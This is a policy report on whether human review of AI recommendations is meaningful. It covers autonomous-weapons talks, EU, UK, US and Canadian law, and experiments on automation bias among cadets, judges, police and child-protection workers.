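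States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group finished three years of work there on 5 September 2026. Its report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A reviewer needs most of those qualities to judge whether a recommendation is sound. According to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), the group adopted the report without publishing it at the time.

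In November the treaty's members gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even a binding treaty might do little about targets that AI recommends, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. A system that sends each target to a person for approval is not an autonomous weapon, however quickly the person approves it.

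China and the United States have also discussed human control with each other. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* noted that Bessent did not make clear whether there was a written mechanism.

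Nearly any army could meet the standard Bessent described. A general who orders an air campaign is a human involved in launching it, even if software then picks 2,000 targets that no one examines.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, people can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

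Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency might try to avoid it by having an employee confirm each result. Europe's data protection authorities limited this option in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

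The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks would almost always refuse a consumer loan if the score was too low.

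The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation for a decision it had not made, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. In this report's terms, the court looked for effective authority and found that it could lie with a company that had no formal say over the loan.

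Under this test, a court that looked only at results might find that a careful official who nearly always agrees with an accurate score draws strongly on it, just like a colleague who follows the score without opening the file. The judgment left national courts to decide, on the facts, how much reliance is too much.

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, and Parliament replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows more automated decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. It gives people the right to an explanation, to human intervention and to contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging this, organisations must consider how much the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

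Under that definition, the initial pause in a Universal Credit advance looks automated, though a claimant would have to persuade a court that a short delay has a significant effect. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could become stricter or weaker without a new Act.

Individuals can complain to a regulator or sue under both the EU and British laws. Neither law does much to help someone whose house appears on a target list, because the GDPR does not cover national security activities outside the scope of EU law, and British law has exemptions for national security and defence.

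### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the design of systems as well as individual decisions. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that governments use for welfare benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions specifically for systems that give recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

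The EU AI Act requires more than one reviewer for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though they may still make the same mistake if they see the same screen. Lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet, so agencies can use the same systems without meeting them. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits and policing, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to the need to give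 companies technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. This is a reasonable concern, since companies can't easily design a product to be "effectively overseen" without a way to measure it.

Once the duties apply, companies that break them will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The Act excludes systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 could therefore apply to a commercial image-analysis tool when a border agency uses it but not when an air force does.

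### Rules for US and Canadian agencies

US civilian agencies follow two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems. For a "high-impact" use, M-25-21 requires an agency to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, ensure suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. M-25-22 extends these requirements to contracts so that an agency can, for example, get the access it needs to monitor a vendor's product.

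Whether a use counts as high-impact depends on whether the AI output is a "principal basis" for the decision. Agencies have used that phrase to remove tools from the high-impact list. M-25-21 limits their room to do this, because a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The weakness is that, in the United States, the agency that wants to use the tool makes the first judgment about how much its staff rely on it, and nobody outside the agency has to check override rates before it makes that judgment. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, a court examined how banks treated the scores.

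Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids part of this problem by covering systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places a system on one of four levels according to how serious and reversible its effects are. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two upper levels a human must make the final decision and people must intervene at specific points earlier in the process. Departments must also publish the assessment, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. Breaches lead mainly to internal measures, but a person can ask a court to review the decision.

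The Canadian approach saves reviewers' time by leaving out minor cases where they would add little. In higher-impact cases, it relies on the human to make a real decision, but a department can satisfy the wording with an official who signs whatever the system recommends.

### Flexible wording and missing proof

| Text | Does it cover targeting support? | Closest it comes to requiring proof that review works |
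|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes, through the attack that follows | Investigators may ask afterwards what checks were feasible |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only within a weapon system | Demonstration before fielding, for certain autonomous weapons |
| Political Declaration | Yes, but it is voluntary | Training |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | A court can examine how strongly a decision relied on a score |
| EU AI Act | Not if the use is exclusively military | Providers document their oversight measures |
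| M-25-21 | No | Tests that reflect expected real-world results |
| Canada's directive | No, it covers administrative decisions | Departments monitor outcomes |

An agency could include its reviewers in the tests under M-25-21 by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many they caught, but the memorandum does not require this. The civilian rules tend to be more specific than the military ones, even though a wrong strike does more harm than most wrong decisions about benefits.

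Governments have reasons for keeping the wording flexible. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States argued that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. In missile defence, for example, a crew facing a salvo has seconds to respond, and requiring a person to approve each interception could get the crew killed. Planning a strike on a building can take days. A single rule for both situations would either endanger the crew or require almost nothing of the people planning the strike. The White House memorandum says that earlier bureaucracy slowed the adoption of AI while competitors used it with little regard for oversight, and the 2026 targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

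Differences in context are a good reason for not specifying how much judgment is required. They don't explain why governments so rarely require a test of whether reviewers catch errors, because the pass mark can vary with context too. Trainers could plant errors in exercises for both a missile crew and a targeting cell, with each working at the speed it expects in war. The argument from competition is weaker still, because a commander who doesn't know how often reviewers catch mistakes can't tell whether faster approvals help forces destroy more enemy equipment or only lead them to hit more of the wrong buildings.

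## Experiments on military tasks

Researchers have run experiments in which they plant errors among correct AI recommendations, a kind of test that governments rarely require. Few serving officers have taken part, so most of the evidence comes from students, cadets and members of the public doing simplified versions of military work.

### How the experiments work

In the usual design, a participant makes a judgment, receives advice, and then keeps or changes the first answer. The researchers randomize whether the advice is correct. Someone who switches from a correct answer to a wrong one shows automation bias, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice may be showing algorithm aversion.

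*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used this design with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Participants read either that it "has undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing.

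Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% among those with a modest background, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

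The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it includes switches made after both right and wrong advice, and correcting a mistake after good advice is an appropriate use of the adviser. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 index.

Less skilled participants were also more likely to switch their answers. With an AI adviser, those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, so for many of them it was reasonable to take advice from a supposedly well-tested system.

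### How often people follow wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the aircraft against a guide. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was hidden.

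| Result with an AI adviser | Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | All easier rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | Only easier rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice | All easier rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice are consistent. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), but the advice was correct in about half of the 516, so nobody could have been misled in those rounds. The regression excludes them, which roughly doubles the rates. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due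 to chance.

The task has only two answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. Cadets whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice, so their 8.3% rate does not mean that they caught the other 91.7% of errors. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If both groups were as accurate in the test as in practice, wrong advice made cadets abandon about 11% of their correct answers and the public about 35%. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published rates imply.

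The figures for refusing correct advice are harder to interpret. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so a refusal rate of 45% of all rounds would mean that participants refused correct advice about 90% of the time they received it. People are unlikely to have distrusted good advice that often, so the figure probably includes many rounds in which the participant had already given the correct answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. This limitation matters because refusing correct output can also kill people, as they say happened when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

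Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public (11.7% and 11.4%). The ratios between these percentages are safer to use than the percentages themselves, because the paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, with no explanation for the difference.

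Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, the description had no connection with accuracy, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right under both descriptions. Officers who respond to claims about testing are therefore more exposed to suppliers who exaggerate how well their systems were tested.

Kahn and colleagues lean towards crediting West Point's training for the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. But the cadets also had more scientific education than the public sample and were much better at the task before any adviser appeared. They all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. Only 45% of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit.

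The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people are still at an early stage of learning about AI. The first point is fair, but the experiment also measures willingness to take an AI's advice, which may well have changed as chatbots spread. Testing a new sample of the public would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

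### Advice that nobody can check

People did much worse in two simulated drone-strike experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. The researchers showed one photograph again without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

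The robot could not analyse the photographs. It disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, whether the participant was right or wrong.

- Among 135 students, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds where the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.
- Among 423 adults online, they reversed it in 67.3% of such rounds, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

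A humanlike body made little difference. In the online experiment, people still reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time when a plain machine gave its advice in a text box, which matters because targeting software looks more like a text box than a talking robot. Participants were more willing to give up an "enemy" identification than an "ally" one, so bad advice was more likely to prevent a strike than to cause one.

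The 67% in the online experiment and the cadets' 8% measure different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant, and some of those reversals corrected a mistake. The West Point figure covers every easier round with wrong advice, including those in which the cadet already agreed with the advice. The rough correction above still leaves a large gap, with the cadets at 11% and the public at 35%.

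Most of the remaining gap probably comes from whether people could check the advice. A cadet could compare the aircraft with a guide, but once the symbol had gone, a participant in the drone experiments had only the memory of a picture seen for less than a second. The researchers had designed the task to make people feel unsure. Online participants who reversed their first answer had been about 50% confident in it, compared with 67% for those who kept theirs. Accepting a second opinion when that unsure isn't obviously foolish, although the robot had told these participants that it could make mistakes. The robot also repeated its disagreement before the final decision to anyone who had not given way.

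Which experiment is the closer comparison for a targeting cell therefore depends on what its analysts can look at besides the recommendation. An analyst with a second sensor and a few minutes to check it is more like the cadet with the guide. If the analyst has only a box on a screen and a confidence score, the drone experiments are the closer comparison, even though Holbrook and colleagues say their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures".

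Some military judgments have no answer to check against, such as how many civilian deaths would be excessive. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on a question like this with 62 US military cadets. The cadets first worked with a robot or human adviser in a command-and-control simulation for three months, far longer than most experiments allow. They then faced a war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

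After this advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended up back at their original answer. There was no control group that answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer only because they were asked again. But overall, the answers shifted towards what the adviser recommended. If a commander's view on the value of civilian lives is this easy to change, the wording of a recommendation can have a large effect on the outcome even when the commander is formally in charge.

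The human adviser swayed cadets about as often as the robot did (48% against 49%). At West Point, too, switching rates were similar for human analysts (6.1%) and AI (6.5%). Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, which would remain if a human analyst replaced the software. But software can spread the problem more widely, because one program can give the same bad advice to every unit that uses it.

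### What officers say they trust

Researchers have surveyed serving officers about AI more often than they have tested officers using it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology used by the Army in a large war, with features such as precision, autonomy and civilian casualties varied at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters.

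Officers' trust in AI averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 when humans and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust averaged 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when the toll was highest. Officers also trusted AI more with international regulation than without it. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

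Lushenko cites a survey of US cadets that he ran with Robert Sparrow, the author of *Killer Robots*, in which the cadets were also reluctant to hand decisions over entirely. He also cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors. He notes in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that earlier research on Australian and Korean soldiers was more descriptive than experimental, so it could not show what causes trust.

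These surveys are good evidence that officers are not uncritical enthusiasts for AI. They are much weaker evidence of whether an officer would catch a wrong recommendation, because an officer can sincerely believe that humans must decide and still approve the wrong building. In Kahn and colleagues' regression, a participant's attitude to AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

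Lushenko's survey also addresses his subject, AI advice on strategy, only indirectly. Officers rated technologies on ground, air or space platforms, and he assumes that the same considerations apply in the war room. He suggests that anyone who doubts this repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

### From the exercise to the operations room

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so the experiments can't measure how much a recommendation shapes a first impression. Sterz and colleagues recommend answering first as a safeguard, but Maven draws a box around a possible target before the analyst has formed a view.

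They also leave out errors of omission, such as missing a protected site that the software never outlined. At West Point, participants in the rounds without advice could not revise their answers, so the researchers could not measure these errors. A reviewer who is good at rejecting bad nominations might still make them.

Participants in these studies also had no superior officer waiting for more targets. Defense One (2026) reported that the West Point researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle make military personnel more likely to trust faulty output. A survey that took cadets a median of 12 minutes cannot reproduce those pressures. Its time limits made the aircraft harder to identify, but cadets faced no consequences for disagreeing with the adviser. However, a commander may have experience, colleagues and other intelligence that a cadet lacks, so some of the features missing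 from these studies may lower the real risk.

Advice in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues was wrong about half the time, much more often than a fielded tool should be. They cite a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. The experiment may therefore understate the share of errors that a fielded tool's reviewers would miss.

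Reviewers could learn from their mistakes if they found out about them promptly. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied the effects of delayed feedback in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. In their naval battle game, 26 video-game players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI adviser for each, and made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. After a bad result, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The study was small and its participants were civilians playing a game, but a targeting cell may wait far longer than seven minutes to learn that it hit the wrong building, or may never find out.

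## Experiments and field trials with public officials

Courts and child-protection agencies make many similar decisions and record what happened afterwards, so researchers can study AI recommendations there on real cases. In two American trials, officials received a risk score only for randomly selected cases. Other experiments use invented cases.

### Advice that matches what people already think

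Green, who later argued for institutional oversight, ran an early experiment on criminal risk scores with Yiling Chen in 2019. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, participants who saw the algorithm's recommendation predicted reoffending more accurately than a control group, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives (wrong predictions that someone would reoffend) for both Black and white defendants, but its effect for high-risk defendants differed by race. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice.

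People may ignore some advice but accept advice that matches their stereotypes, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They found no sign of automation bias. They then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert.

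In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen report that police officers also prefer advice they agree with. They gave 124 Dutch street officers online scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes, and the officers chose which of two locations to cover. They trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their professional intuition more than ones that contradicted it. This habit protects the public when the system is wrong and the officer is right, but it also makes officers less likely to follow a good recommendation that would correct their own mistake.

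### Overseeing a system known to discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants did not take part as public officials, but their task resembled an official's choice between applicants.

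The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict how applicants would perform. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" model left them out. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how gender and nationality affected each applicant's grade.

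Participants followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic model, which gave men better grades, turned the preference for women into discrimination against them.

Neither model had much influence on any single choice. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion. But over the roughly 5,700 choices that 477 people made with the generic model, a small influence in one direction was enough to reverse the gender bias.

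EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, although the reviewers probably discriminated less than the generic model would have alone, because they departed from its advice so often. They departed from the fair model's advice just as often. Their pay also rewarded picking high performers but not treating applicants fairly. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 people, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

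Biased advice may have more influence when candidates are otherwise equal. In an American hiring experiment, four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and only details such as names signalled their race. Participants' choices followed the bias of simulated AI suggestions, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in real bail hearings. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report on the experiment, describes it as the first real-world randomised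 trial of how such risk scores affect judges' decisions.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 75.5% when the judge did. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the tool, and the higher figure alone could lead an auditor to overestimate how much the judge relied on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly say that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, which is the rate for recommendations the judge never saw.

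Measuring accuracy was harder, because nobody knows how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Let G be the share of all defendants who would behave well on a signature bond. Let C be the share who received one and did behave well, and R the share who received one and did not. The judge's errors are the bad releases, R, plus the unnecessary bail decisions, G − C:

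Error rate = R + G − C

Researchers can't observe what share of all defendants would have behaved well without cash bail, but the share should be the same in both groups because scores were assigned to cases at random. It therefore cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates, so the recommendations changed some decisions without measurably improving their accuracy. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it.

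Overrides can help, depending on the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm by overriding it. These judges seemed to make good use of facts in the case file that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is not a strong sign of future misconduct. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from sentencing recommendations to show leniency based on a defendant's age, marital status and employment, but also to give Black defendants longer sentences.

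Stevenson and Doleac also found that the Virginia tool's influence fell over time, whereas critics of human oversight often expect reviewers to become complacent as they get used to a system. Judges may have learned where the tool was weak, or returned to old habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no sign in the research of over-reliance by judges and that the tools have had modest effects at most. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small falls in both incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

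These findings come mostly from American courts using simple statistical tools, which judges have reason to doubt. Researchers often measure such a tool by the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who does not. A review of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges might respond differently to a more accurate system.

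### A risk score for child-protection teams

The best evidence that officials can use a score well comes from a large county in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a 17-month trial there with about 170 social workers. Grimon and Mills say the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge. In the Colorado trial, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigated roughly 30%.

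The tool scored from 1 to 20 how likely the agency was to place each child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and used no information about the new allegation. Workers knew this, and their training included examples of cases in which the score should not determine the decision. For example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, but state law requires an investigation.

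A computer randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and the household kept that status if someone reported it again. The sample had 4,681 children. The same pool of workers handled both groups and knew about the trial. A worker read the whole allegation aloud, another looked up the score if it was available, and the team talked until everyone agreed. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

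Grimon and Mills then used hospital records from across the state to see what happened to the children:

| Outcome when workers could see the score | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | Down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions with an injury | Down 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | Down 60% | 0.004 |

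The change in the index is about a ninth of the gap between children the agency removed from home during the trial and those it did not. The results are promising but not secure, because the fall in injuries is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the researchers had named the six kinds of visit in advance but not the index that combines them or the comparison of the worst 1%. They found no significant change in later reports of abuse or in removals to foster care, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

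Teams with the tool chose different children to investigate but, surprisingly, did not investigate more children overall or more with high scores. Among the families they investigated, the share of children found to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%. Children they did not investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent children in the control group. The difference was largest at a score of 20, where later harm among children who were not investigated was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 with it.

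The meeting notes suggest why. With the score available, workers more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them consider what had changed. Many high-scoring children had also had a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to think about family history.

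The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, and with it the rates were comparable. But the sample had only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

### Remedies for poor review

Designers can use cognitive forcing functions, such as asking people to decide before they see a recommendation or making them wait for it. A 2021 paper listed in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) reports that these measures can reduce over-reliance. The simulated drone strikes showed that they are not enough by themselves, because people also need a way to check the advice. Officials who commit to an answer first may also become more attached to it, especially if they already prefer advice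 that agrees with them, as the Dutch police officers did.

When reviewers must decide before seeing the advice, the agency loses much of the time it hoped to save, because they have to work through every case unaided. Showing the advice after reviewers have heard the facts, but before they decide, can take less time. The Colorado teams heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, as they would have without the tool, and the tool did not significantly change how long they talked. Every team used this order, though, so nobody can tell how much it contributed to the result.

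Explanations have a poor record in policing experiments. Selten and colleagues found that even short, case-specific explanations had no effect on officers' trust. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), researchers gave retired police officers and members of the public text, pictures or both to explain a predictive-policing system. The combination raised the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no format helped people to trust the system only when they should. Selten and colleagues also cite some research in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and some in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice. Explanations also take time to read, and at 30 seconds each, those for 1,000 recommendations would take more than eight hours of staff time.

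Telling people how uncertain a recommendation is may not make them use the information. The Colorado tool displayed the chance of removal at each score (14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20), but workers appear to have discussed only the score. Displayed probabilities can also be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of criminal risk tools check whether people given a 10% risk reoffend about 10% of the time.

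Warnings are easy to give but may do little to prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the bias comes from motivation and the organisation of work as well as from a system's design, so telling people about it may not be enough. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate but followed it as often as the fair one. Kahn and colleagues also caution that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so even a warning that worked might not address both.

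Planting known errors among real cases is mainly a way to measure vigilance. The experiment with the generic model did this in a controlled setting, where the researchers knew the model's fault and could count how often people went along with it. In the earlier illustrative unit, which reviews 1,000 recommendations in 480 hours, 20 planted errors would take up 9.6 hours of review. Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers caught eight of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. With 200 planted errors and the same 40% caught, the range would narrow to roughly 33% to 47%. The agency would also need a reliable way to withdraw any planted case that a reviewer approved before anyone acted on it by stopping a payment or launching an attack.

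A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose that 50 of the unit's 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the first reviewer catches 20. If a second reviewer independently catches 40% of the remaining 30, the total rises to 32. Adding the second reviewer almost doubles the hours of review, and if that person wrongly rejects 2% of correct recommendations, the unit loses about 19 more of them.

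In Colorado, larger teams achieved fairer results on some measures when they had the score, but Grimon and Mills could not show that larger teams protected children better, and team size was not randomly assigned. Group review also takes a lot of staff time. A quarter of the discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, which for a team of five is at least 75 minutes of combined working time on one report.

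### When people and tools do better together

A combination can improve on the person and still be worse than the tool, or the reverse, so a fair test needs both comparisons.

| Study | Combination compared with people alone | Combination compared with the tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | More accurate predictions | Less accurate predictions |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No higher earnings | Lower earnings for most participants |
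| Ben-Michael and colleagues | No significant difference in accuracy | Fewer errors on missed court dates and violent crime |
| Grimon and Mills | Less harm to children | Slightly less harm, but not a statistically significant difference |

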